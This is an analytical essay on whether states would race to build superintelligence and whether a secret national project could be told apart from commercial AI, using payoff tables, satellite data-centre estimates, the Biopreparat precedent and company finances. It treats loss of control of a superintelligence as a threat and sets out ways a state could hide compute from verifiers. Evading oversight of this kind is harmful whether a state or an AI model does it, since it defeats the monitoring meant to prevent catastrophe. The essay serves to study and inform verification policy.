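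The danger of losing control follows from the military assumption in two ways. A system that could defeat any army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. It would also have to be far ahead of every other AI system, including those its rivals were building, and that probably requires very rapid progress. Methods that controlled last month's model might not work on this month's, and developers would have little time to invent new ones. Katzke and Futerman do not estimate how likely loss of control is, and say only that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should think it more likely.

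They illustrate the trust dilemma with a table of payoffs, but the table seems to contain a mistake. It gives 10 to each side if both hold back and 1 to each if both race. If only one races, it gives 0 to the racer and 2 to the state that held back. With those numbers, holding back would always be better, and neither side would need to verify anything. That contradicts their text, in which a state should race if its rival does. Swapping the two unequal payoffs fixes the problem:

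| | State B holds back | State B races |
|---|---|---|
| **State A holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **State A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

State A's payoff comes first in each cell. Let p be the chance that State B holds back. State A's expected payoff is 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p), or p + 1, from racing. Holding back is better if p is more than 1/9. Even if State A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that State B is cheating, it can expect to do better by keeping the agreement.

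This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification need not be perfect. They also suggest that it might play only a partial role, because two governments that knew each other to be rational would also know that neither had a reason to cheat. Inspections might then be needed mainly to establish trust at the start.

The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though. If the payoff for racing alone is T and the others stay the same, the threshold is 1/(11 − T). State A needs p above 1/3 when T is 8, and above 1/2 when T is 9. If T is more than 10, State A does better by racing even when it is certain that its rival will hold back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

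The threshold also depends on the payoff for being left behind. The table gives 0 to a state that holds back while its rival races, only one point less than if both raced. Yet Katzke and Futerman also say that a state concerned with survival would count being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome is worth −10 and T is still 2, the threshold rises from 1/9 to 11/19, or about 58 per cent.

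In another example in their paper, the United States would need even more confidence that China would hold back. In it, the United States is close to building superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. It also believes that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will go ahead, which it considers as bad as losing control itself. Katzke and Futerman conclude that a state concerned only with survival would build it. By the same reasoning, it would stop only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not go ahead. The example leaves out the dangers of war and of concentrated power at home. If these raised the total risk of building superintelligence to 50 per cent, the United States would need to be only 50 per cent sure that China would not go ahead. For the required confidence to fall to 1/9, it would have to expect disaster in about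 eight attempts out of nine.

### Can anyone win safely?

Katzke and Futerman's argument requires the threshold, T, to stay below 10. A threshold that low depends on the assumption that a state racing alone could not expect to win safely. A government that expected to build superintelligence, control it and avoid an attack might put T well above 10.

In Coe and Vaynman's model of arms control, a more valuable weapon calls for closer monitoring. Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about superintelligence because they expect it to endanger its owner. A decisive military advantage increases both the weapon's value and the danger to its owner, so whether states need more or less monitoring depends on which increases faster.

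A state that cheats while its rival holds back also faces less danger than one in an open race. It has no competitor close behind, so it can take longer over safety tests. It may face an attack only if someone discovers the project. Some danger would remain, since progress could still be too fast to control and success would give a few people enormous power. But estimating the payoff as if the race were open will make secret cheating look worse than it is.

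Verification helps keep the payoff from racing alone low. Suppose a state that races alone gets 2 if its rival finds out and 12 if it escapes notice. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and holding back is the better choice if p, the chance that the rival also holds back, is above 1/8. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, racing alone is worth 7 and the threshold rises to 1/4. At 20 per cent it is worth 10, and nothing the rival could do would make holding back the better choice. In this example, verification can work when it is far from perfect, but not when it is poor. Knowing that the other government was rational would not help, because a rational government that expected to win undetected would cheat.

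In other models too, the type of game depends on the balance of risk and reward. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) compares the benefits of being first with the perceived risks of hurrying. States are more likely to speed up when the benefits are greater, and may still do so when the risks are greater, although cooperation then becomes more stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that adding cumulative risks, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

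Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, worked out where the boundaries lie. In their model a state can race, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pause and remove the risk. They set the value of a "safe win", meaning supremacy without catastrophe, at 1 and measure the cost of catastrophe, C, against it. Take two equally advanced states in a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty about the technology. According to their formulas:

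- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, they face a trust dilemma.
- If C is above about 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

If the states put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent instead of 15, the trust dilemma begins at about 2.9 instead of 1.6. A government that trusts its safety methods therefore has to fear a worse catastrophe before it will pause.

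The trust dilemma can also disappear when one state is far ahead. If the leader would win 90 per cent of the time when both states made the same choice, no value of C produces a trust dilemma. Both states race if C is below about 1, and both pause if it is above about 3.7. In between, the leader pauses and the other state races to catch up, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Reassuring the weaker state about the leader's intentions would not prevent this, because the weaker state races precisely when it expects the leader to pause.

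Roussel and colleagues' model also makes pausing more attractive than a lasting ban would be, because states that pause can still build superintelligence later and win safely. Under the agreement Katzke and Futerman have in mind, neither state builds it while the agreement lasts, so a government that badly wanted a safe win would give up more by agreeing than by pausing.

Some experts doubt that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage. In Kreps and colleagues' volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably disarm a nuclear power, because nobody could test such an attack realistically and the defender could use decoys, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. If Fearon is right, falling behind is less frightening and the case for racing is weaker, but Katzke and Futerman's case that racing would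 be disastrous is weaker too. Governments might race anyway because, as Karl Mueller points out in the same volume, leaders act on what they believe AI can do, whether or not they are correct.

Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would require a sudden leap in capability, because if progress were gradual, rivals could keep up or intervene before it was too late. A sudden leap would also fit their claim that a superintelligence project would stand apart from civilian AI, since there might be few intermediate systems for anyone to use before superintelligence was finished. Gradual progress would weaken the usual reason for racing, but it would also make the project harder to separate from commercial AI, because each step could be a product already in use.

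## Could an outside observer tell such a project from commercial AI development?

A large AI data centre is easy to see, but its purpose is much harder to determine. Anyone can buy a satellite photograph of the building and estimate its computing capacity, but the photograph will look the same whether the computers are training a superintelligence for a government or a commercial chatbot. Katzke and Futerman expect satellites to detect the construction of a superintelligence project easily. They are probably right, but rivals would also have to distinguish the project from a commercial data centre.

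Vaynman and Volpe's four attributes (physical characteristics, development pathway, deployment pattern and speed of conversion) can be used to test whether rivals could tell a national superintelligence project from a company's training of its next commercial model.

### What satellites can and cannot show

AI chips sit so close together that ordinary air conditioning cannot cool them, so the cooling equipment is placed around the building or on its roof. The research group Epoch AI uses this equipment to find AI data centres in satellite images, as its *Methodology* explains. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse or factory. They count and measure the cooling units to estimate how much power the computers can draw, then estimate the number of chips from that power and the type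 of chip the owner was buying at the time.

Epoch's cooling model gave estimates between 77 and 118 per cent of the other figures Epoch had for comparison. Epoch adjusted the model to fit those same figures, so errors elsewhere may be larger. Epoch once estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site, more than the city of Seattle uses on average, because it had mistaken one type of cooling unit for another.

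In November 2026 Epoch AI published an analysis of Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Horinger has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts Horinger's capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, or the same as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Colossus 2 has more than a million H100-equivalents.

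Epoch used satellite images to follow the construction of each building. It judged that the first was running by June 2025 because it looked complete and its turning fans had left coloured smears in the image. In March 2026, Epoch saw what looked like water vapour above that building's cooling towers, but none above another building, which still had a crane over it. Satellite images can also help to distinguish AI from ordinary computing, because AI chips need heavy cooling, which one zone of the campus lacked.

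Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* describes how Epoch estimated that the site held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of its 910B chips. The chips were not visible by satellite, so Epoch started from the site's estimated power and used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. It checked the power estimate against the site's other equipment. The cooling implied 286 megawatts for four buildings, compared with 304 for the substation and 230 for the backup generators.

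Even after a thorough analysis, Epoch sometimes cannot tell who uses a site, because AI companies rent much of their computing power and often keep the arrangements secret. Information about a site's purpose tends to come from people. For example, TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia for inference, not training. This information came from people familiar with the plan and could not have come from photographs.

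The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found satellites much better at following construction than at monitoring a finished site. In April 2025 a company building a data centre in the United Arab Emirates announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Once a site is running, little may be visible from above except parked cars. Newer satellites that photograph heat could show whether the computers are busy, but not what they are computing.

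As of late 2026, the largest data centres, which Katzke and Futerman expect a project to need, belong to companies and are growing fast. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Colossus 2 had 0.4 gigawatts of power in January and could reach 2.4 by the end of the year, according to the Russian article *Colossus Илона Маска растёт на глазах* (2026). Epoch AI found that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since 2024. At that rate, a state-built site three times as large as any company's would stand out for about 11 months.

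### Does superintelligence need its own methods?

AI training has no publicly known step that only a superintelligence project would take, whereas a nuclear bomb needs more highly enriched uranium than a power station does. Companies build their products by first training a model to predict text, then using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to success. Many also have the same goal as a state project would. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) notes that all the major US AI companies have named superintelligence or artificial general intelligence as their goal.

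Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, found much the same problem in telling military AI from civilian AI. Both need data, algorithms and computing power, and a computer that simulates the climate can also simulate a war. The more general a model is, the more cheaply an army can adapt it. Hickey still thought computing power, the only one of the three inputs that takes up space and draws electricity, was the most promising for telling the two apart.

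An observer who tracks only computing power will miss progress that comes from elsewhere. In January 2025, DeepSeek surprised US officials with R1, a model it had developed with far less infrastructure than its American rivals used. The company attributed this partly to better algorithms. If a state project found a method that companies did not have, the difference would be in its code, and a rival would need a spy or a defector to learn of it.

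### Missing customers, guards and silence

A state project might use the same machines and methods as a company but have no customers. An intelligence service that could measure the site's internet traffic might then notice that very little was coming out. But a company's training site also sends little to the public, and companies keep some models for internal use. A state could also use a tenth of its chips to serve ordinary customers as cover.

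Soldiers guarding a site would raise more suspicion of a national project, although a company whose model weights are worth billions of dollars also has good reason to put up fences and hire guards.

Recruitment may be the hardest thing to hide. Many leading AI researchers know one another, and they would notice if dozens of colleagues left their jobs and would not name their new employer. A state could avoid this by leaving the researchers in their jobs and contracting with their employers.

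In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred that the United States was working on an atomic bomb because Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. He wrote to Stalin urging him to start a Soviet bomb project. The change was revealing because physicists had published freely until then. Silence from an AI company would be weaker evidence of a secret project, since these companies already withhold technical details for commercial reasons. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, for example, it did not disclose the model's size or how it was trained, citing both competition and safety. It would be stronger evidence if a university group that had published every month suddenly stopped.

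### How fast a commercial cluster could change its purpose

AI data centres take time to build, which gives rivals some warning. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the build time for OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, at about two years, although SpaceX's Colossus 1 reportedly took only 122 days. Repurposing a finished site is much quicker. If it is already training a commercial model, the operators can stop that job and start another on the same equipment.

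Colossus 1 has already changed users in this way. Elon Musk's company xAI built it and trained its own models there, but Epoch AI now lists Anthropic, a competitor, as the user. Musk's side still owns the chips. A government could become the user of a site by signing a similar contract, and nothing visible from above would have to change.

A cluster built for inference would take more work to convert. It may lack the fast connections between chips that the largest training runs need, and its customers would have to go elsewhere. But a growing share of the computing in modern training consists of running the model to attempt tasks or write text for later training, and that work is much easier to divide among machines. There are also many chips to convert, since Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power probably does not go to the most advanced models.

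Most of the warning time would therefore come from the training run, which can last for months. But a rival would have to know that the run had started, and a commercial cluster that was already busy would look the same from the outside.

### Spreading the work over several sites

A project may not need one enormous site. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* concluded from a worked example that training across many sites is technically feasible. The example was a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, each near a gas power station with spare capacity, with 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre connecting them.

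Each site would hold a copy of the model and process its share of a batch of training data. The sites would then combine their results, update every copy identically and start on the next batch. In Epoch's example, a batch takes about 4.8 seconds. If combining results across sites takes no more than a quarter of a second, a 100-day run would take at most five days longer.

A signal takes only about 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so distance is not the obstacle. Moving enough data is difficult, because the imagined model has 72 trillion parameters (another name for weights) and each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, Epoch estimated that the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

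Companies have already tried this on a smaller scale. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Epoch expects companies to prefer single large sites for as long as they can find enough power for them.

Spreading a project across several sites makes the size of any one site a poorer clue, but it does not hide the sites. The smallest in Epoch's example would have a capacity of 300 megawatts, well above Horinger's today. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each site would still be too big to keep secret, and that laying so much fibre would require large construction projects that are easy to track. The fibre argument is weaker for a state that controls its own telephone network, because it could lay the cable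 as part of ordinary upgrades. Developers can also greatly reduce the fibre needed by having the sites exchange results less often, though this may make training less efficient.

### How much could stay hidden

Epoch thinks that comparisons with the Manhattan Project are misleading about secrecy. A gigawatt data centre needs thousands of construction workers from several organisations, and its cooling equipment is hard to miss. Smaller sites are easier to miss. Epoch estimates that its database covers 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 per cent), and says that many data centres below 100 megawatts may be missing from it. Intelligence agencies have better images and other sources, so they presumably miss less.

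By a rough calculation, a site just under 100 megawatts could have the computing power of about 100,000 H100s if it used the Nvidia chips in Epoch's 10-gigawatt example. That is roughly what xAI used to train Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. With Huawei chips, at Horinger's ratio of computing to power, the site would have the equivalent of about 48,000. To match Colossus 2, a state would need about 11 such sites with Nvidia chips, or more than 20 with Huawei chips.

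The project could put some of its data centres inside factories. The largest aluminium smelters use more than a gigawatt of power, so a data centre's electricity use would not stand out there. The data centre would still have to release its heat, but smelters already give off a lot.

China may find chips harder to hide than buildings. Aqib Zakaria estimates in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that China has bought, smuggled, made or rented abroad the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s. A secret data centre with as much compute as Colossus 2 would use about 40 per cent of that, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage.

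A smaller diversion could go unnoticed because the total is so uncertain. Zakaria was confident in it only to within an order of magnitude. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, reached nearly the same total by estimating how much computing China needs, but warned that the agreement might be a coincidence. Corvino's estimate depends on the share of China's chips in use at any moment, which could be anywhere from 10 to 30 per cent. Each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the figure for Horinger.

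The strictest estimate, in MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, assumes a treaty under which governments locate and track most AI chips from the start. Someone evading the treaty could keep each group of chips small enough to escape the rules, but would then need tens of thousands of groups. Technicians would have to visit each one, so many people would be able to report the network.

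This suggests that a project the size of the largest commercial sites would be very hard to hide, while one a tenth of that size might not be. The smaller project would matter if its researchers found much more efficient methods. But a state does not need to hide a large project's buildings if it can pass them off as commercial.

### What a suspicious sign is worth

Suppose an intelligence agency is watching 400 large AI sites and believes that 5 per cent of them, or 20, belong to superintelligence projects. (These figures are invented.) It then photographs huge cooling towers at every site. Commercial sites are as likely to have these towers as project sites, so each site still has a 5 per cent probability of belonging to a project, however sharp the photographs are.

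Suppose that soldiers guard half of the project sites but only one in 20 of the commercial sites, which makes guards ten times as likely at a project. The agency would find soldiers at 10 of the 20 projects and at 19 of the 380 commercial sites. The chance that a guarded site is a project would be 10 in 29, or about 34 per cent, up from 5 per cent for any site. If the agency accused every guarded site, it would still be wrong about two times in three, and it would miss the 10 projects that have no soldiers.

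A second sign that was also ten times more likely at a project would raise the probability to 84 per cent, but only if the two signs were independent. Guards and secrecy about staff can both come from a fear of theft, in which case the agency would learn little more from seeing both than from seeing one. The result also depends on the agency's starting belief. If it had begun at 1 per cent, the soldiers would have raised the probability to only 9 per cent.

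AI Frontiers gives a plausible example of a false alarm, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is racing ahead, but the chips are for a national cloud computing service.

A site's power use, cooling and size are good evidence that it is running AI chips, but they reveal little about what the chips are being used for. To learn that, a rival would probably need human sources, budgets or documents. It took about 15 years for an insider who could expose the Soviet biological weapons programme to come forward.

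### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then expanded its biological weapons programme. In 1973 and 1974 it set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines, medicines and other microbiological products. But generals ran it, and the Ministry of Defence paid for its weapons work. By the late 1980s it employed more than 30,000 people at dozens of institutes and factories.

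Biopreparat's cover was good because much of it was true. It made vaccines and antibiotics, and the tanks in which it grew bacteria could serve civilian or military purposes. Some of its factories would have produced weapons only in wartime. One of these, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, was part of a complex that made agricultural products. Ken Alibek, who ran the weapons plant there before he became Biopreparat's deputy director, later said the plant could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in under a year.

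Western governments suspected a Soviet biological weapons program long before they had proof. US satellites photographed several sites that looked like weapons plants. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from an army laboratory in Sverdlovsk, which was not part of Biopreparat, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, but some American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted more than a decade.

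The cover failed in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected during a trip to France. He told British intelligence how large the programme was and described its work on plague. Britain and the United States then privately pressed the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, about it. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four sites and saw equipment that made them more suspicious, including chambers for testing airborne germs. Their hosts insisted that the work was defensive. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. Alibek left for the United States the same year and gave a much fuller account.

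An AI project as ambitious as Biopreparat would be easier to detect in some ways. It would need a power station's worth of electricity and chips that only a few companies can make, whereas Biopreparat's equipment fitted into ordinary factories and used far less power. Many AI researchers can also take their skills to a foreign competitor. Soviet scientists could not, and they could rarely travel abroad at all.

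In other ways the AI project would be harder to detect. The Soviet programme had to test germs in the open air on an island in the Aral Sea. No drug company does this, so anyone who learned of the tests had strong evidence of a weapons programme. A superintelligence project might do only what leading AI companies also do. Pasechnik also had something definite to report, because he knew he was working on banned weapons. An engineer on an AI project might not know whether the next model would be a superintelligence or just a better product.

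A delay in detecting a superintelligence project could also do more harm than the delay in detecting Biopreparat, which stayed hidden for about 15 years without deciding the Cold War. At the recent growth rate of the largest AI data centres, the record for a single site more than quadruples in 15 months.

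## Would the project depend on the civilian economy and feed it?

A state's project would need money, chips, researchers and methods, whether the state hid it inside a commercial data centre or built a separate site. Companies now have most of these. The project's models might also be useful to businesses and armies long before any of them was a superintelligence. Readers raised two similar objections when Katzke and Futerman published their claim that a project would not be integrated into the economy.

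One argument was that useful AI gradually becomes superintelligence. AI systems are getting better at many tasks, and more and more of those tasks, such as writing software, help to improve AI. If this continues, nobody will be able to say where commercial development stops and a superintelligence project begins.

The other was that a project would produce many useful models on the way, which would spread into the economy and the armed forces while the work continued. The Manhattan Project's intermediate products did not spread this way, because nobody else had a use for them. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, for example, one plant partly enriched uranium and passed it on to the next. Oak Ridge later supplied hospitals and laboratories with radioactive isotopes, but the first shipment left in August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan.

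The two efforts also began differently. An opinion article in Mint calls them polar opposites because the US government started the atomic project, ran all of it and understood the science. AI development began with companies. Even *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report that considers who should own and fund a national effort, begins with private laboratories that believe they are about to build superintelligence.

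### Replies to the objections

Katzke and Futerman can answer the first objection that the case for racing already assumes a sudden leap. They also think a state might gain more from spreading human-level AI through its economy than from developing it first. But a government might start a project even if progress were gradual.

A state could meet the second objection by keeping everything secret. It would have reason to hide even products that did not lead towards superintelligence, because outsiders could test them and rivals could then rule out those approaches. But the state would give up whatever its products could have earned.

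Progress may also be gradual for years, with a separate project becoming worthwhile only near the end. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, call this last stretch a "runway". It begins when basic research has divided the problem into parts that many people can work on at once, so that extra money speeds up the work. In 1932 the United States could have spent 40 per cent of its GDP on nuclear physics and probably still not have had a bomb by 1935, because nobody knew what to spend it on. Between 1983 and 1993, the US defence research agency DARPA made the mistake of spending about $100 million a year pursuing what is now called artificial general intelligence, long before the field was ready.

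A state that waits for the runway can let companies pay for the early research. But Levin and Maas did not think a late sprint had to be separate from the civilian economy. A government could secretly support private companies and spread the work over many places. They also described a case with no runway, in which a single cheap discovery turns existing systems into general intelligence. The companies that owned those systems could use the discovery at once, and a large state project would add little.

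In 2020 Levin and Maas took low spending on AI as a sign that the runway had not begun. Five technology companies each had research budgets above $10 billion a year, but no AI laboratory had secured even a few billion a year. By the same test, the situation looks very different in 2026.

### Money

Levin and Maas expected a sprint to cost about $80 billion a year, which they thought was effectively beyond private companies. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), a study for Epoch AI, used the same method with newer figures. It applied the peak shares of US GDP spent on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, 0.4 and 0.8 per cent, to today's economy.

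*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the planned 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, about six times the Manhattan Project's share. Some of that pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, but the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter alone, nearly as much as a full year of Apollo.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak, as a share of today's GDP | $122 billion a year |
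| Apollo programme at its peak, as a share of today's GDP | $244 billion a year |
| Capital spending of four technology companies, 2026 | $720–740 billion |
| Anthropic's revenue, at the rate of the third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion a year |
| Anthropic's spending commitments due within 12 months | $70 billion |
| All of Anthropic's spending commitments | $895 billion |

The last three rows come from the accounts of one AI company, Anthropic. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*, its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 13 times that of the same period a year earlier. In the third quarter, its $17 billion in revenue from customers covered all but $567 million of its operating costs.

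Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* notes that Anthropic's commitments are nearly seven times its $132 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the company is counting on future customers and investors to pay for most of the computing it has ordered.

A rich state could afford a project on the scale of Apollo. It would not have to match the whole industry's spending, much of which goes to serving customers. But it would have to cover costs that customers and investors now pay, and keep covering them as they grew.

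Private money could also run short. *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that five large technology companies could spend up to $828 billion on infrastructure this year, and that fears about this spending had helped wipe $1 trillion off the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies. If investors stopped paying, a government that wanted the work to continue might have to fund it, even if it had never planned a separate project.

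### Chips and power

Berg and Ho also estimated how much computing power a US project could gather. They projected Nvidia's sales to American buyers and assumed the government would pool most of the chips. That gave the equivalent of about 27 million H100s, enough by the end of 2027 for a training run about 500 times as large as any up to mid-2025.

They estimated that the chips would draw 7.4 gigawatts, while New York City draws an average of 5.7. They did not expect power to limit the project for long, because the United States already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could direct some of that capacity to the project under the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it put its own orders first.

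Those 27 million chips are most of the chips that American companies would otherwise have bought, so a project of this size would take the place of much of the civilian AI economy. Much of the project's speed would also come from taking over civilian computing. Berg and Ho estimated that putting existing computing under one organisation would give the largest project four to five times as much computing as it would otherwise have, and would bring progress forward by about a year even if nobody built anything new.

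A single company may soon need as much power as the national project Berg and Ho imagined, which would use 7.4 gigawatts at a single site for one training run. The chip designer Broadcom put Anthropic's demand at 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, according to a conference call cited by the investment research firm 22V Research (2026). However, Anthropic will use some of this power to serve customers, and it need not all be at one site.

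The companies have also booked much of the supply in advance. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic has committed about $161 billion to Broadcom, $121 billion to Google, up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX's AI business and $110 billion to Amazon. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. When customers wanted more than it had, it bought $5 billion of computing at short notice, at considerably higher prices than in its long-term contracts. Buyers with enough money can still face delays. Fitzgerald notes that Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

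A ministry that ordered chips in December 2026 on Anthropic's usual terms would get them between December 2027 and June 2028. To get them sooner, it would have to outbid the companies, use legal powers to get priority, or take over existing capacity. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan could prompt a national project and at the same time cut off much of Nvidia's chip supply.

China would find it harder to build a project alongside its companies, since a single site the size of Colossus 2 would take up so much of its AI computing capacity.

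### Staff and methods

A project would not need many people. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts the company's staff at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, up about 170 per cent in a year. A core team of 300, in line with the few hundred researchers Aschenbrenner had in mind, would be about 6 per cent of that staff.

It would be hard to recruit the right 300 people. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, and a ministry has nothing similar to offer. Katzke and Futerman add that strict security, such as close surveillance of staff and air-gapping (cutting computers off from outside networks), could put off the best researchers. Foreign researchers might not get security clearance at all. A contract with the researchers' current employer would avoid much of this difficulty, but then the project would no longer have its own staff.

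Researchers would bring methods with them, and better methods would reduce the project's computing costs. A reader who replied to Tabarrok explained that Aschenbrenner treats a better algorithm as dividing the cost of the computers. If a method needs a fifth of the computation, a $20 billion cluster can do the work of a $100 billion one. The reader also thought that AI, unlike electricity, has a step that a government can monitor and control, just as the bomb had uranium enrichment. If so, a state could concentrate on the largest training runs and leave the rest of the industry alone. But it would still need people who know how to carry out those runs, and they work for companies.

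A state that tried to reinvent the methods would lose time. Before a very large training run, developers test their techniques in a series of smaller ones, and Berg and Ho warn that extra chips do little to shorten this sequence. They suggest that the sequence is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. A new team without a company's records of failed tests would have to repeat many of those failures.

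### Users and what they teach a developer

Customers give a developer information as well as money. They bring problems that its staff would not have thought of, and they complain when a model gets something wrong. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 over the past year.

Information about how people use models may matter more as the models improve. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in its models' capabilities. When tests no longer register gains, a developer has to learn what a model can do by watching people use it.

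A project can do some training without customers. Computers can check many answers in mathematics and programming automatically, and Anthropic already uses its own models to generate data. A project cut off from the civilian economy could probably make a lot of progress in these subjects. It would have more difficulty in medicine or business, where a mistake may be discovered only after someone has acted on the advice.

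The state could find users among its own staff, since a large government employs doctors, engineers, lawyers and soldiers. But relying on them would spread the project's models through the government and the armed forces, leaving the project with fewer links to the civilian economy and more to the military. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, military secrets are the ones states most want to hide from inspectors.

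### Commercial models in military use

The US armed forces already use models that companies developed for the market. Maven, a military system that helps select targets, reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the start of the US-Israeli war on Iran in February 2026. Businesses use the same family of models to write software. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in an attack that hit a school. If the supplier cannot tell what its model did in a military operation, a foreign observer is unlikely to be able to distinguish the model's civilian uses from its military ones.

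Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026) reports that the Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the two fell out. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. The department moved from one commercial supplier to another rather than to a model of its own.

This evidence is about today's models. A superintelligence project might instead withhold its models from everyone until it had finished. But a government that had started the project for military advantage would then have to leave its own forces with weaker commercial models, perhaps for years. The Manhattan Project never faced this choice, because an unfinished bomb was no use to the army.

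### Are the companies already separating?

The best evidence that a project could become separate is that companies have begun to keep some of their strongest models off the market. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic refused in April 2026 to release its model Mythos Preview to the public until it had safeguards against the model's most dangerous abilities, which included finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. OpenAI planned to give a similar model only to a small set of companies.

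In August Anthropic disclosed another model, called Model 2, that it had no plans to release. Staff used it heavily for programming, autonomous tasks and generating data. The company described it as one of many experimental versions that it trains but does not intend to sell. Model 2 was a smaller improvement over its predecessor than Mythos had been.

By November some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises a 24 November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* adds that one option was limited access through business, scientific and mathematical applications.

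If companies stopped selling their best models, the objection about intermediate products would be much weaker, because a state that took over such a company would get a leading model that already had no customers. But internal models still feed the economy indirectly, because they write code and generate data for the models that companies do sell. Results from unreleased models can also become public, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis did when the Claude model behind it was unreleased. A sealed project that designed a new drug would affect the economy once someone manufactured the drug.

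AI is also taking over part of the research. Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and the company reported signs that its models were getting better at automated research and development. Research involves more than writing code, and someone still has to decide what to try. If AI systems came to do most of that too, a project would need fewer people and would depend mainly on chips and the weights of a good starting model.

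Faster research would also widen the gap between internal models and products. Suppose a company always waits six months before selling a model. If AI makes research three times as fast, those six months contain as much progress as 18 months did before. Progress toward superintelligence could still be gradual inside the company while customers saw less and less of it. This is the most plausible way for Katzke and Futerman to be right about the last stage of a project even if their critics are right about the earlier years.

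### What it would cost to seal a project

A state could obtain sites and chips quickly by buying out existing contracts. Cape Fear Advisors found one such contract in SpaceX's prospectus (*Anthropic, Adding It Up*). Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for capacity at two groups of data centres until May 2029, and either side can cancel. A government could take over that capacity by offering SpaceX more, which would leave Anthropic with less to serve its customers.

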